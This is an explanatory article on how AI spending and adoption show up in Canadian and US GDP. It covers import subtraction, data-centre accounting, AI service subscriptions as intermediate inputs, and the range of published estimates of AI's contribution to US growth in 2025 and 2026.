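# AI's effect on Canada's GDP compared with the United States

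## What the November 2026 analysis found

On 12 November 2026, Rachel Morgan reported for the Canadian outlet Global News on a new analysis of the effect artificial intelligence (AI) has had so far on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in a country in a given period. According to Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*, AI is adding to GDP in the United States, but its effect in Canada has been "net-neutral". Global News linked the Canadian result to slower adoption and said long-term productivity gains are still possible. The headline and summary give no figure for either country.

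AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres, wiring them and writing software all count as production in the country where the work happens, and firms that use AI can produce more with the staff they have. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Toronto think tank, calls these the infrastructure-driven and adoption-driven channels. A country can rely mostly on one of them. *AI in Canada* (2026), from TD Bank's research arm, TD Economics, says the early gains in the United States reflect spending on data centres and hardware more than any broad use of AI in production. GDP growth from AI may therefore come from construction and equipment orders, and it doesn't imply that anyone has become more productive.

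On the same day, Global News also published *Canada faces ‘gradual and bumpy recovery,’ KPMG economic outlook says*. The article covered a forecast by the accounting firm KPMG, which expects "tepid" growth in 2026 and blames the trade war with the United States. That forecast concerns the economy as a whole and is separate from the AI analysis.

### Two readings of "net-neutral"

Global News wrote in its summary of the story that "a slower adoption" of AI has had a net-neutral effect on Canada's GDP, which can be read in two ways. Literally, it means that Canadian firms adopted AI late and the delay neither helped nor hurt GDP. It could also mean that AI itself has had no net effect on Canada's GDP because firms adopted it late.

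The claim that AI has had no effect on Canada's GDP means that GDP would be the same today without AI. Someone can accept that and still think GDP would be higher by now if Canadian firms had adopted AI faster. The claim that slow adoption has had no effect rules out that possibility.

The headline, "AI is not adding to Canada's GDP", favours the reading that AI itself has no effect, since it is plainly about AI and not about delay. That claim is also more interesting and the natural one to test. But the literal reading, that delay has no effect, still matters because both could be true. If using AI has not yet raised measured output much anywhere, then its use has added nothing in Canada, and faster adoption would have added nothing either. Slow adoption then could not explain the difference between Canada and the United States, and the explanation would have to lie elsewhere, most obviously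 in building rather than use.

"Net" is also ambiguous, because a net effect of zero can mean that almost nothing happened or that sizeable gains and losses cancelled out. Firms might have gained output from AI and lost about as much to the disruption of installing it. Or a country might have spent heavily on AI equipment but imported nearly all of it, which would add little to GDP because GDP counts only domestic production. In that case, the zero would not show how many Canadian businesses use AI.

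### What it means to add to GDP

A small invented economy illustrates the terms. In its first year, it produces goods and services worth $1,000 million, and its people work 20 million hours. In the second year, it produces 2% more and prices rise by 3%, so the total in dollars is about $1,051 million. Statisticians remove the effect of higher prices to get $1,020 million in first-year prices. This is *real* GDP, which has grown by 2%.

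Now suppose that $5 million of the extra $20 million came from building a data centre, with local workers and local materials. To get the *contribution* of the data centre to growth, divide its $5 million by the $1,000 million that the economy started from. The answer is 0.5 percentage points. Of the 2% growth, half a point came from the data centre and a point and a half from everything else. Economists use percentage points here because the contributions of all the parts then sum to the growth rate. (It would also be correct to say that the data centre accounted for a quarter of growth, and the two ways of putting it sometimes get mixed up.)

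Suppose that in the third year the builders keep the same pace and put up another $5 million of data centre. GDP is still $5 million higher than it would be without them, but their contribution to growth is zero because spending did not increase. If the building stops, the contribution turns negative, at about half a percentage point. An investment boom raises growth only while spending keeps rising. AI can therefore add to the level of GDP without adding to its growth rate that year, and two analysts who use different measures can appear to disagree when they do not.

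*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. In the first year it was $50. If the second year's $1,020 million took the same 20 million hours, productivity rose 2%, to $51. If people instead worked 2% more hours, GDP grew just as fast but productivity did not change. Productivity growth is what allows income per hour to rise over the long run, and it is the kind of gain Global News meant by "long-term productivity gains". The $5 million could also have come from firms that used AI to produce more in the same hours, without any data centre being built. GDP would be the same, but unlike a gain from construction, this one would not end when the building work did.

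Labour productivity was already growing much faster in the United States than in Canada. TD Economics puts US growth at 2.6% in 2025, up from an average of 1% a year from 2010 to 2019, and Canadian growth at 0.45% a year in the mid-2020s, down from 0.83% before. TD's economists write that AI does not explain all of the American outperformance, only that the gains coincided with a surge of investment in computing infrastructure. Economists at the financial cooperative Desjardins (2026) trace at least part of the divergence since the pandemic to a decade in which the United States invested far more steadily than Canada in computer equipment, software, and research and development. Much of that decade came before the present AI boom. Canada would probably have a productivity shortfall today even without the boom, so the shortfall alone is weak evidence about AI.

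### Four claims in one sentence

The finding bundles together several claims that need different evidence and could turn out differently:

1. AI has added to GDP in the United States.
2. AI has not, on net, added to GDP in Canada.
3. Slower adoption is the reason for the Canadian result.
4. Long-term gains for Canada remain possible.

The claim that AI has added to US GDP has the most data behind it, but how much it has added is uncertain. Spending on AI is enormous and easy to see, but some of it goes to imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were making contributions of about equal size to US growth. It is also unclear whether the use of AI has added anything beyond this spending.

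Showing that AI had no effect on Canada's GDP is harder than showing a large effect, because the measurements must be fine enough to have detected a small one. Two months before the Global News story, the Bank of Canada was more guarded, writing in *The AI transformation* (2026) that AI is already reshaping the economy but that its impact on what Canada produces "remains uncertain". That is different from finding a neutral effect, though the same data can lead to either conclusion. A small Canadian building boom would be unsurprising, since the C.D. Howe Institute finds that the country has world-class research output but middling infrastructure and a middling record of turning research into products.

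Slow adoption is the most doubtful of the four explanations. Canadian firms may not be slow to adopt AI. Mortgage Professional's *Canada's AI adoption* (2026) reports an analysis by the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), published after the Global News story, that puts the Canadian adoption rate roughly level with the American one. Even if Canadian firms are slow, that may not be the cause. If TD's economists are right that the early American gains come from spending on data centres and hardware, then Canada lacks that investment, and the share of Canadian businesses that use AI would have little to do with it. A country could lead the world in adoption without a construction boom if it rented all of its computing from abroad.

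The lack of an effect today does little to rule out long-term gains. The C.D. Howe Institute uses the "productivity J-curve" to explain why the early stages of adoption often fail to register in national statistics. Firms that take up a new technology first spend time and money reorganizing around it, so measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises. This reasonably explains how a real benefit could go unmeasured for years, but it fits poorly with the explanation by slow adoption. If early adoption does not show up in GDP, an economy that adopted quickly might also have little to show for it yet, and an American lead in adoption, if there is one, would be a poor explanation of an American gain. The later rise is also not guaranteed. TD Economics says lasting gains depend on further investment in data, systems and skills, and on firms changing how they work. It adds that smaller firms,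 fragmented markets and weaker investment in intangibles (assets such as software and research) make those gains harder for Canada to achieve.

### Canada's economy in late 2026

Any effect of AI on Canada's GDP has to be detected in an economy that was growing unevenly during a trade dispute. Real GDP rose 0.5% in the third quarter, or 0.4% per person, after rising 1.0% in the second, according to Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026* (2026), released on 30 November. BNN Bloomberg's *Economy grew 2.2% annualized in Q3 despite September decline* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure as 2.2%, the growth rate if that pace continued for a full year; economists had expected 1.5%. In September alone, GDP fell 0.3%, the largest monthly drop since December 2022, according to Xinhua's *Canada's GDP rises 0.5 pct in Q3* (2026). That month, the United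 States answered Canadian counter-tariffs with new tariffs and import bans. Economists told Bundale (2026), in *New U.S. tariffs, import bans unlikely to dent Canadian near-term growth*, that the direct damage would be slight but that a stall or contraction in the fourth quarter had become more likely. In October, before Statistics Canada raised its second-quarter figure, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut its forecast for Canadian growth in 2026 to 1.1%, as Wilson reported in *Global economic outlook cuts Canada’s 2026 growth forecast to 1.1 per cent* (2026). That forecast compares the whole of 2026 with the whole of 2025, so it can be well below the annualized rate for one good quarter.

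AI's contribution to third-quarter growth is hard to find. Statistics Canada credits the growth mainly to investment in structures and to household spending. Hospitals and universities, home renovations, and new trucks and sport utility vehicles stand out. Exports fell 0.6% and imports fell 0.9%. Business spending on machinery and equipment, which would include servers, fell for the first time in a year. These figures don't prove that AI contributed nothing, because the broad categories mix AI with everything else that firms buy, and one quarter is a short time.

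The agency estimated second-quarter growth at 0.8% in August and had revised it to 1.0% by November, partly because firms had invested more in machinery and equipment than the first count showed. A revision of 0.2 percentage points could easily hide a small AI effect or create the appearance of one. The third-quarter drop in equipment spending also reduced GDP less than it might seem, because imports of the same kinds of goods fell too.

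## How spending on AI is counted in GDP

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up what buyers spend on a country's output:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

*C*, consumption, is what households spend on goods and services. *I*, investment, is what businesses spend on new buildings, machinery, equipment and software, plus new homes and additions to inventories. *G* is what governments spend on public services and on lasting assets such as roads. *X*, exports, is what the country produces and sells abroad, and *M*, imports, is what it buys from producers abroad. The equation is an identity, which means it holds in every country and year because of how statisticians define the terms. It is not a theory of what makes an economy grow.

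Buying from abroad doesn't reduce GDP, even though the formula subtracts imports. Households, businesses and governments buy both foreign and domestic products, so *C*, *I* and *G* already include imports, and statisticians subtract them to leave only domestic production. *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018), a teaching essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the example of a $30,000 imported car. The purchase adds $30,000 to both consumption and imports, so GDP doesn't change. If an American factory builds the car with $10,000 of imported parts, consumption still rises by $30,000 but imports rise by only $10,000, so GDP rises by $20,000.

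The car parts are an *intermediate input*, something a firm buys and uses up in making another product. *C*, *I* and *G* include only final purchases, so the parts appear there only within the price of the finished car. *M* includes them directly. This matters for AI because much of what businesses buy from AI companies is also an intermediate input.

Another way to calculate the same total, often easier to follow, is to add up each producer's *value added*, which is the value of what it makes minus its intermediate inputs. The car factory's value added is $30,000 minus $10,000, or $20,000 again. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses both methods to trace AI through the American accounts, along with a third that adds up wages, profits and other income from production. All three methods have to give the same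 total.

### Building a data centre

Suppose a Canadian company builds a data centre for $100 million. It pays $60 million for servers from abroad and $40 million to Canadian builders and engineers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by the difference, $40 million.

The *gross contribution* of the project is the full $100 million, before subtracting imports. The *net contribution* is the $40 million left after subtracting them, which is the amount the project added to GDP. If the economy produced $10 billion the year before, the gross contribution is 1.0 percentage point of growth and the net contribution is 0.4 points.

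The net contribution depends entirely on the import share:

| Imported part of a $100 million project | Gross contribution | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $30 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| $60 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| $90 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

The last row could be a company that buys $100 million of foreign servers and puts them in a room it already owns. Investment would rise by $100 million, but GDP would not change, because statisticians add the $100 million as investment and subtract it as imports.

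An import share of 60% is realistic for a country that doesn't make servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a modern AI data centre in the United States costs about US$4.5 million for each rack of Nvidia servers, including US$3 million (67%) for the rack itself. Electrical systems account for another 12%, cooling and ventilation 8%, the building 5% and land 3%. Land adds nothing to GDP because nobody produces it. If a country also had to import all the electrical and cooling equipment, only about a tenth of the cost would be domestic production, though in practice some of the money for those systems pays local electricians and fitters.

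A data centre that added nothing to GDP during construction can still add to it once it is running, because the computing it sells is domestic production. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, are quite optimistic about the size of this contribution. At the prices cloud companies quoted in October 2025, renting one rack for a year cost between US$6.6 million and US$10.1 million, while the rack cost US$4.5 million to build and roughly US$0.2 million a year to run. They infer from this that new data centres could soon add about as much to US GDP each year as they cost to build.

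That inference holds only if the centres run nearly full and final users buy a large share of the output. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, a defence department's computing as government spending, and a foreign firm's as exports. But when a domestic carmaker rents computing, the computing is an intermediate input, and GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more as a result. The economists know of no data on how sales divide between these groups. They assume that final users take a large share because most firms outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt AI. GDP is also "gross", meaning that statisticians do not deduct wear on equipment. Servers need replacing often, so a country that imports them will keep sending part of the centres' revenues abroad.

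### Getting from the accounts to an estimate

For a real economy the subtraction is much rougher, because the US accounts have no line for AI. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate how much investment in information processing equipment and software contributed to growth, then subtract the contribution of technology imports. This covers all computing, not just AI. They also measure production by adding up growth in value added in industries such as computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. The production count can be higher than the spending count because it includes services sold from existing data centres. The economists deliberately leave productivity gains among firms that use AI out of both counts.

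The official figures could also be too low. Statisticians may mistake some AI servers for intermediate inputs and so leave them out of investment. And when an American company designs a chip that a factory in Asia makes, the accounts may not record all of the American company's income as exports of services.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, use a somewhat different method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They count software, data centres, power facilities and computers. To calculate each category's contribution to annualized GDP growth, they multiply its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its growth during the quarter, then by four, with a small correction for compounding. A category that made up 2% of GDP and grew by 5% in the quarter would contribute about 0.4 percentage points.

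Imports also have to be subtracted, but some imported computers, such as laptops that students buy, have nothing to do with AI investment. The estimate therefore multiplies trade in computers by the share of capital goods (equipment that businesses use) in the combined trade in capital and consumer goods. If capital goods made up 60% of such imports, 60% of computer imports would count against AI investment. Because this percentage comes from goods of every kind, the method probably subtracts too little in a year when most imported computers are servers, which leaves the net contribution too high. Errors in the other categories add to the uncertainty. For example, power facilities include plenty of wiring that serves ordinary factories.

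Still, the choice between gross and net figures can matter more than any of these details. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that the Federal Reserve economists estimated AI's contribution to US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after.

### Paying for an AI service from abroad

Most businesses that use AI pay for access to somebody else's data centres rather than building their own. Suppose a Canadian manufacturer sells $100 million of goods a year and buys $40 million of materials and services from Canadian suppliers, so its value added is $60 million. It then starts paying an American company $10 million a year for an AI service.

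This payment is an intermediate input, not an investment, because the manufacturer uses up what it pays for during the year and owns nothing at the end. Highfill and colleagues make the same distinction in their examples, where custom AI software that a company buys outright for $100 is an investment and a three-month, $25 licence for an AI code generator is an intermediate input.

If the manufacturer's output does not change, Canada's GDP falls by $10 million. The manufacturer's intermediate inputs rise from $40 million to $50 million, so its value added falls from $60 million to $50 million. In the spending identity, *M* rises by $10 million and the other terms are unchanged, since customers still pay $100 million for the same goods. The imported car did not lower GDP because buying it added a new final purchase that offset the import. Here final purchases are the same as before, but $10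 million of their value has shifted from domestic to foreign production. The loss comes out of the manufacturer's profits. No firm would accept that indefinitely, but it could easily do so for a year or two while it learned what the service was useful for.

If the service replaces another imported software subscription that cost the same, GDP doesn't change. But suppose the manufacturer previously spent the same amount each year buying imported software outright. Those purchases counted in both *I* and *M*, so they cancelled out. The subscription counts only in *M*, so GDP falls by $10 million even though the manufacturer sends the same amount of money abroad. This accounting quirk applies to any switch from owning imported software to renting it.

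The service could instead replace a Canadian supplier. Econofact, a site that checks economic claims, notes that imports can lower GDP indirectly when they displace domestic goods and services. The manufacturer's own value added stays at $60 million, because it pays $10 million either way, but the supplier loses $10 million in sales. GDP falls by $10 million if the supplier produced all of that itself, or by $7 million if the supplier spent $3 million of it on imports. The loss lasts until the supplier's workers and equipment are producing something else. Similarly, if the manufacturer uses the AI service to save $10 million in wages, it breaks even, but GDP is $10 million lower until the workers who left are producing something elsewhere.

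GDP rises only when the manufacturer's output increases by more than the cost of the service. If the service costs $10 million, an extra $10 million of output leaves GDP unchanged, while an extra $15 million raises it by $5 million, assuming that the manufacturer needs no additional materials.

| What the $10 million service does | Effect on Canada's GDP |
|---|---|
| Output does not change | −$10 million |
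| Replaces another imported subscription | $0 |
| Replaces a fully Canadian supplier | −$10 million, until its resources find other uses |
| Replaces $10 million of wages | −$10 million, until the workers find other jobs |
| Raises output by $10 million | $0 |
| Raises output by $15 million | +$5 million |

"Net-neutral" can describe a country that ignores AI or one that imports its servers. It can also describe a country whose firms replace old foreign software with new, or whose firms' productivity gains from AI are worth exactly what they pay for it. Gains at some firms may also offset losses at others, in which case the total might look quite different two years later, once the losing firms have cancelled their subscriptions or worked out how to use them. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what Canadian firms bought, from whom, and what happened to their output, as well as the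 GDP total.

The same AI subscription can also affect GDP differently in the two countries. If an American manufacturer pays an American AI company $10 million and gets nothing useful for it, the manufacturer's value added falls by $10 million, the AI company's rises by up to $10 million, and US GDP barely changes. If the manufacturer is Canadian, its value added also falls by $10 million, which lowers Canadian GDP, while the payment is a US export and adds to US GDP. A Canadian household's subscription to an American chatbot adds equally to consumption (*C*) and imports (*M*), so it has no direct effect on Canadian GDP.

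All of this assumes that the service is an import, which depends on where the computing happens. The draft *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, from the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, treats a payment to a provider abroad as an import of computer services. If the customer pays a local subsidiary that runs its own data centre in the country, the sale is domestic, even if the subsidiary sends its profits to a foreign parent. Those profits leave the country as income, but GDP measures production within the country regardless of who owns it. A customer who has a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the risk of operating it may count as the server's economic owner, which would make the contract closer to an investment than to a subscription.

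Billing arrangements can also affect which country's GDP includes the production. In one of the guidance's examples, a customer pays 100 to a company's headquarters in one country, which passes on 60 to a subsidiary in another country where the servers are. Ideally, statisticians would record an export of 100 from the country with the servers. They rarely know enough about where the computing took place, so the guidance allows figures based on actual payments, which give that country an export of only 60. If the servers were in Canada, 40 of production in Canada would be counted in the other country's GDP.

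### What the accounts miss or record late

A dollar buys a different amount of AI each year, though the examples so far have assumed otherwise. Suppose the manufacturer's bill stays at $10 million while the price of AI of a given quality falls to one-sixteenth of what it was. The manufacturer then gets 16 times as much AI for its money, and real GDP should reflect that increase because it is meant to track quantities. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they will record no change in quantity.

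If statisticians miss a fall in the price of AI, whether they understate real GDP depends on who buys it. When one American firm sells AI to another as an intermediate input, they understate the seller's output and the buyer's inputs by the same amount, so total US GDP comes out about right. When Canada imports AI, the same mistake can make its real GDP slightly too high for a given measure of final output, because statisticians understate the real volume of imports and subtract too little. Cheaper foreign AI benefits Canadians because they can buy more with the same money, but it raises Canada's GDP only if they produce more with it.

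The understatement is more likely to arise in the firms that use AI. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. For example, if a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages and charges half as much per page, its revenue stays the same. Unless the price index reflects the lower price, the agency's output will appear flat even though it has doubled.

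A person who uses a free chatbot to draft a letter spends nothing, so this use adds nothing to consumption in GDP, however useful the letter is. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, note that a substantial share of consumer AI is free and that revenue-based measures don't count it. This is more a limit of the concept than an error, because GDP was never meant to measure how much people benefit from what they use. AI could therefore benefit Canadians without raising Canada's GDP.

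Reorganization inside a firm causes a timing problem. Highfill and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose staff develop an AI customer-service application. The research is worth $50 and the finished software another $50, so statisticians record $100 of investment and $100 of GDP, although the company sold nothing. If the same staff had instead rewritten procedures, retrained colleagues and tidied up customer records so that an AI system could use them, the company might have valued that work just as highly, but statisticians would have counted most of it as an ordinary running cost. If the work had also taken people away from serving customers, measured output would have fallen.

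According to Statistics Canada's *User Guide* (2016), the agency counts research and software as assets, but it did not count databases at the time because it lacked the source data. In *From Hype to Output* (2026), Rosalie Wyonch of the C.D. Howe Institute describes early adopters of AI spending on data and skills. Recording that spending as a running cost contributes to the early dip in the productivity J-curve.

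Even when AI raises measured GDP, the gain may be hard to attribute to AI. It appears in the output of hospitals, banks and warehouses, and the national accounts don't separate it from gains from better management or a good year.

### A separate GDP for AI

Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada have tried to measure AI activity that is hard to see in the ordinary accounts. Their paper, which the Bank published as staff research, covers the United States and gives no figure for Canada. They imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island, and they define "AI GDP" as the island's GDP. The island imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and exports AI services. Training a new model counts as investment because the model helps to produce services later. The island also imports its chips and data centres, so these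 purchases cancel out in its GDP, as the foreign servers do in the last row of the data-centre table.

Korinek and McKelvey build it up as follows, in billions of US dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train and develop models | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Plus sales of AI services | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP (totals differ slightly because of rounding) | 102.5 | 250.7 |

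In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. After adjustment for price and quality, it grew by 2,658%, compared with 2,600% in 2024.

The gap between the two rates comes mostly from one estimate. Korinek and McKelvey looked at the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and found that the price per token (a fragment of a word) was falling by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But answers were also getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer of a given quality fell only about 16-fold, or 94%. If spending on AI services rises to 2.4 times its earlier level and each dollar buys 16 times as much, the quantity of AI services grows nearly 39-fold. Training grows more slowly, at around ninefold a year.

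A smaller example shows why GDP may hardly grow in the meantime. In the first year, an AI company answers one million questions at $1 each and takes in $1 million. In the second year, it answers 27 million equally difficult questions at 9 cents each and takes in $2.43 million. Its output has grown by 2,600%, but its revenue has grown by only 143%. If other firms bought all those answers as intermediate inputs and sold no more than before, GDP would not have grown at all. The actual sector is also small, with an AI GDP of US$250 billion, close to the yearly revenue of US passenger airlines.

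The 2,600% figure is best read as a measure of how fast the capacity to produce AI services is growing. At 2023 prices, the AI output of 2025 would be worth about US$31 trillion, which is roughly what the entire US economy produces in a year and more than anyone would have paid. People ask AI systems so many questions partly because the answers now cost almost nothing, and the last few million answers are probably not worth much to anyone. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by scores on standard tests, and they acknowledge that the link between these scores and economic value is uncertain and that people use powerful models for trivial tasks. They also had to assume that companies split their computing about equally between training models and running them, and that profit margins stayed stable.

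Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound on how much the ordinary accounts could understate growth. If every improvement in AI services had passed straight through into final goods and services, US real GDP would have grown faster than reported, by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They do not believe that this happened. Earlier research on the internet and computer chips found that statisticians had missed some output, but too little to explain weak productivity growth, and they accept that conclusion. They are concerned about a future in which AI replaces human labour on a large scale and its prices stop falling so quickly. For the present, they don't claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough to materially change headline GDP.

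## How much AI has added to US GDP

AI has added to US GDP, though far less than the sums spent on it would suggest. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the most complete estimate for late 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Other published estimates range from slightly below zero to 92% of all growth. Much of that range comes from economists measuring different things over different periods, but they also disagree about imports and about what Americans would otherwise have done with the money and labour.

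### From 92% of growth to "basically zero"

The 92% figure also comes from Furman, who found a year earlier that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). The share is so high largely because the rest of the economy grew little. If 4% of an economy expands by 25% and the rest doesn't grow, GDP grows by 1% and the small category accounts for all of it. The figure also ignores imports, and it covers a broad category. The ING economist James Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, points out that information processing includes medical instruments and photocopiers.

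It is safer to give AI's contribution to growth in percentage points than as a share of growth. The Bank of Canada's *Consumption spending and AI-related investment have boosted US GDP growth* (2026), a chart from January, includes computers, software, research and development, and data-centre buildings, again without subtracting imports. These contributed 0.8 points to annualized growth in the first quarter of 2025, 1.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third, when total growth was −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.4% respectively. AI-related investment accounted for about 32% of growth in the second quarter and 14% in the third, but a share is meaningless for the first because the economy shrank. Gizmodo cites a St. Louis Fed estimate of 39% for the third quarter. That is hard to reconcile with 14% unless it covers the first three quarters together, for which the Bank of Canada's numbers give 34%.

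Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, took imports into account and reached a very different answer. In the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026), an interview broadcast on 8 January, he said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Futurism quotes him as saying this was because most AI equipment comes from abroad. By September, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put the current net contribution at about 0.1 percentage points.

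Estimates of how much hardware has added to US GDP depend on how exports are treated. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), Federal Reserve staff calculated that imports of high-tech equipment were equal to about 70% of US spending on it until 2019 and almost 100% by 2025. But the United States also exports such equipment, and imports minus exports came to only about 60% of spending in 2025. An economist who subtracts all imports from spending will find that hardware added almost nothing to GDP, while one who subtracts only net imports will find that it added something.

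### The fourth quarter of 2025

The fourth-quarter figures from Soto and colleagues, 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, are annualized. AI investment therefore added about 0.035% to GDP within the quarter, one-fourth of 0.14%.

TD Securities, the investment-banking arm of TD Bank, concluded that AI reduced growth by nearly 0.6 points in the same quarter. Its strategist Eli Nir estimated that AI-related investment added 0.7 points and imports subtracted 1.3, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. The Fed economists' estimate for investment is almost the same as Nir's, but Axios gives their estimate for imports as 0.61 points, less than half of his.

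The estimates probably differ because they subtract different goods. Nir includes semiconductors as well as computers. Soto and colleagues leave out semiconductors sold separately, subtract exports from imports, and scale down the result to exclude consumer goods. Imported semiconductors also go into American cars and appliances, so Nir may have subtracted too much. Soto and colleagues may have subtracted too little, because they omit semiconductors that go to American plants that assemble servers.

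For 2025 as a whole, Nir, like Hatzius, found a contribution of about zero, because investment had outpaced imports in the first three quarters. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes this, estimating 0.4 points on the official data, or 0.6 after correcting for computer equipment that Morningstar believes the official figures miss. Morningstar objects that the zero estimate leaves out the buildings, cooling and other non-computer equipment in data centres, along with spending on AI services that the accounts treat as investment. The objection about buildings is a good one, since they are the part of a data centre with the most American content. It probably justifies a figure somewhat above zero, but buildings are a small part of the cost.

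### Why quarterly figures swing

Soto and colleagues' net figure rose from 0.14 points in the fourth quarter of 2025 to about 0.7 in the first quarter of 2026. Axios reports 0.73, with growth at 2.1%, while Menzie Chinn gives 0.63, with growth at 1.6%, in Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*. Much of a jump like this can come from the delay between importing hardware and installing it, so the increase does not mean that AI became five times as important to the economy.

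Suppose a supplier imports $10 billion of servers in December, keeps them in a warehouse, and delivers them to a data centre in February. In the GDP identity, investment includes additions to inventories, so the imports and the stock in the warehouse cancel out. When the servers leave the warehouse, inventories fall and investment in equipment rises by the same amount. GDP never changes. But a typical AI estimate counts only installed equipment minus imports and ignores the warehouse:

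| $ billion | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers imported | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Servers installed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Change in inventories | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Effect on GDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI estimate (installed minus imported) | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Change in the AI estimate from the previous quarter | −10 | +20 | −10 |

The last row shows the effect on growth, which swings from a loss to a gain twice as large and back again. Even small amounts can noticeably change growth. US GDP is roughly $8 trillion a quarter, so $10 billion is about 0.12% of it, or about half a percentage point when annualized. That is more than three times the Fed economists' net figure for the fourth quarter.

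Swings like this occur in real data. In an Atlanta Fed model's forecast for the second quarter of 2026, net exports took 1.3 percentage points off growth. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) linked this to a jump in AI-related imports. Tariffs can also bring purchases forward. A single quarter is therefore a poor guide to how much AI is adding to GDP, and an estimate covering a year or more is more reliable.

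Knightley compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes much of the timing problem. The share of growth he attributes to technology depends heavily on the definition. It is 50% if he counts all information-processing equipment, software and data centres without subtracting imports, 44% if he counts only computers and software, and 36% once he subtracts net imports of computers and semiconductors. He settles on about a third. The economy grew by roughly 2% over that year, so a third is about 0.7 percentage points, several times Goldman Sachs' figure.

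That estimate is probably too high. Knightley counts nearly all the recent increase in software investment as AI, although software spending would have grown without it. He also converts the value of imports into quantities with a price index for electronic components, whose prices have risen sharply. If component prices rose faster than the prices of finished servers, his method understates import growth and subtracts too little. He suspects his estimate is somewhat too high, but would lower it only slightly.

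### The third quarter of 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency had estimated 3.4% a month earlier. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. The 0.9-point revision was larger than most estimates of AI's entire contribution to growth.

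Initial data showed investment in computers and related equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Imports also rose, and analysts at the Russian firm Euler calculated that foreign AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth (Коммерсантъ, 2026, *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*). They thought buyers were rushing to beat a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December. Investment in the same equipment offsets the import subtraction, although the newspaper concluded that AI investment is, for now, holding back the American economy.

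Chinn found for Econbrowser, using the revised third-quarter data, that AI investment and AI imports roughly cancel out. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, so the full contribution was probably a little above zero. It also leaves out inventories. His Econbrowser colleague James Hamilton noted in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories made the biggest difference between the second quarter and the third. If some of those inventories were servers and chips waiting for delivery, part of the import drag was only a matter of timing.

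The highest recent figure is 1.3 percentage points, from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). It is much closer to the gross estimates than to the net ones.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | First three quarters of 2025 | Computers, software, research, data-centre buildings | No | 0.8, 1.2 and 0.6 points of annualized growth |
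| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, data centres, power facilities, computers | Both ways | 0.75 points of annualized growth before, 0.14 after |
| TD Securities, in FXStreet | Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes, including chips | About −0.6 points of annualized growth |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" growth |
| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including buildings and services | Yes | 0.4 points of growth, or 0.6 with corrections |
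| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes, after deducting exports | About a third of growth, or 0.7 points |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes, including chips | About zero growth |
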